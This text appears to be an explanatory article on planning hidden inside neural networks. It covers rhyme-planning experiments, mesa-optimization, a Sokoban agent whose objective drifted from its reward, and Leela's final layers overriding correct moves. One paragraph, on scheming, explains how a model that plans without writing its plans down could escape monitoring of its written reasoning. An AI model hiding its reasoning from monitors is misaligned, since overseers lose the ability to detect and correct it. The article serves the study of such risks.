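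A model may contain information about a future word without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme at the line break in large models from three families. They then replaced this information with that for a different rhyme. Google's Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of trials, but the largest Qwen and Llama models they tested almost never did. Those models instead relied on the last word of the first line when producing the rhyme. All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the results don't show how far ahead the strongest systems plan.

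### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, worry about *mesa-optimization*. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019 for cases in which training produces a network that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, which might differ from the one its trainers rewarded. People have to find that objective inside the trained network, whereas they can read A*'s goal test in its code.

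The Sokoban network is a small, harmless example, because it learned something slightly different from the score its trainers used. It lost 0.1 points for every step during training, but according to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), the values in its internal plans did not depend on a plan's length.

Hidden planning could also make monitoring less reliable. Developers can check a model's written reasoning for signs of *scheming*, which means secretly working towards its own goals. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model able to plan without writing its plans down could avoid this check. They found little complex planning in the models they tested, but planning ability grew with model size.

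Finding an algorithm inside a network also doesn't establish that it controls the output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favoured the correct move but its final answer was different. The look-ahead was working normally, and in 97% of these puzzles the network's own value estimate favoured the correct move. Its last layers had shifted towards safer play, often rejecting a winning sacrifice. With that preference weakened, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles, so a test based only on its original moves would have underestimated its ability.
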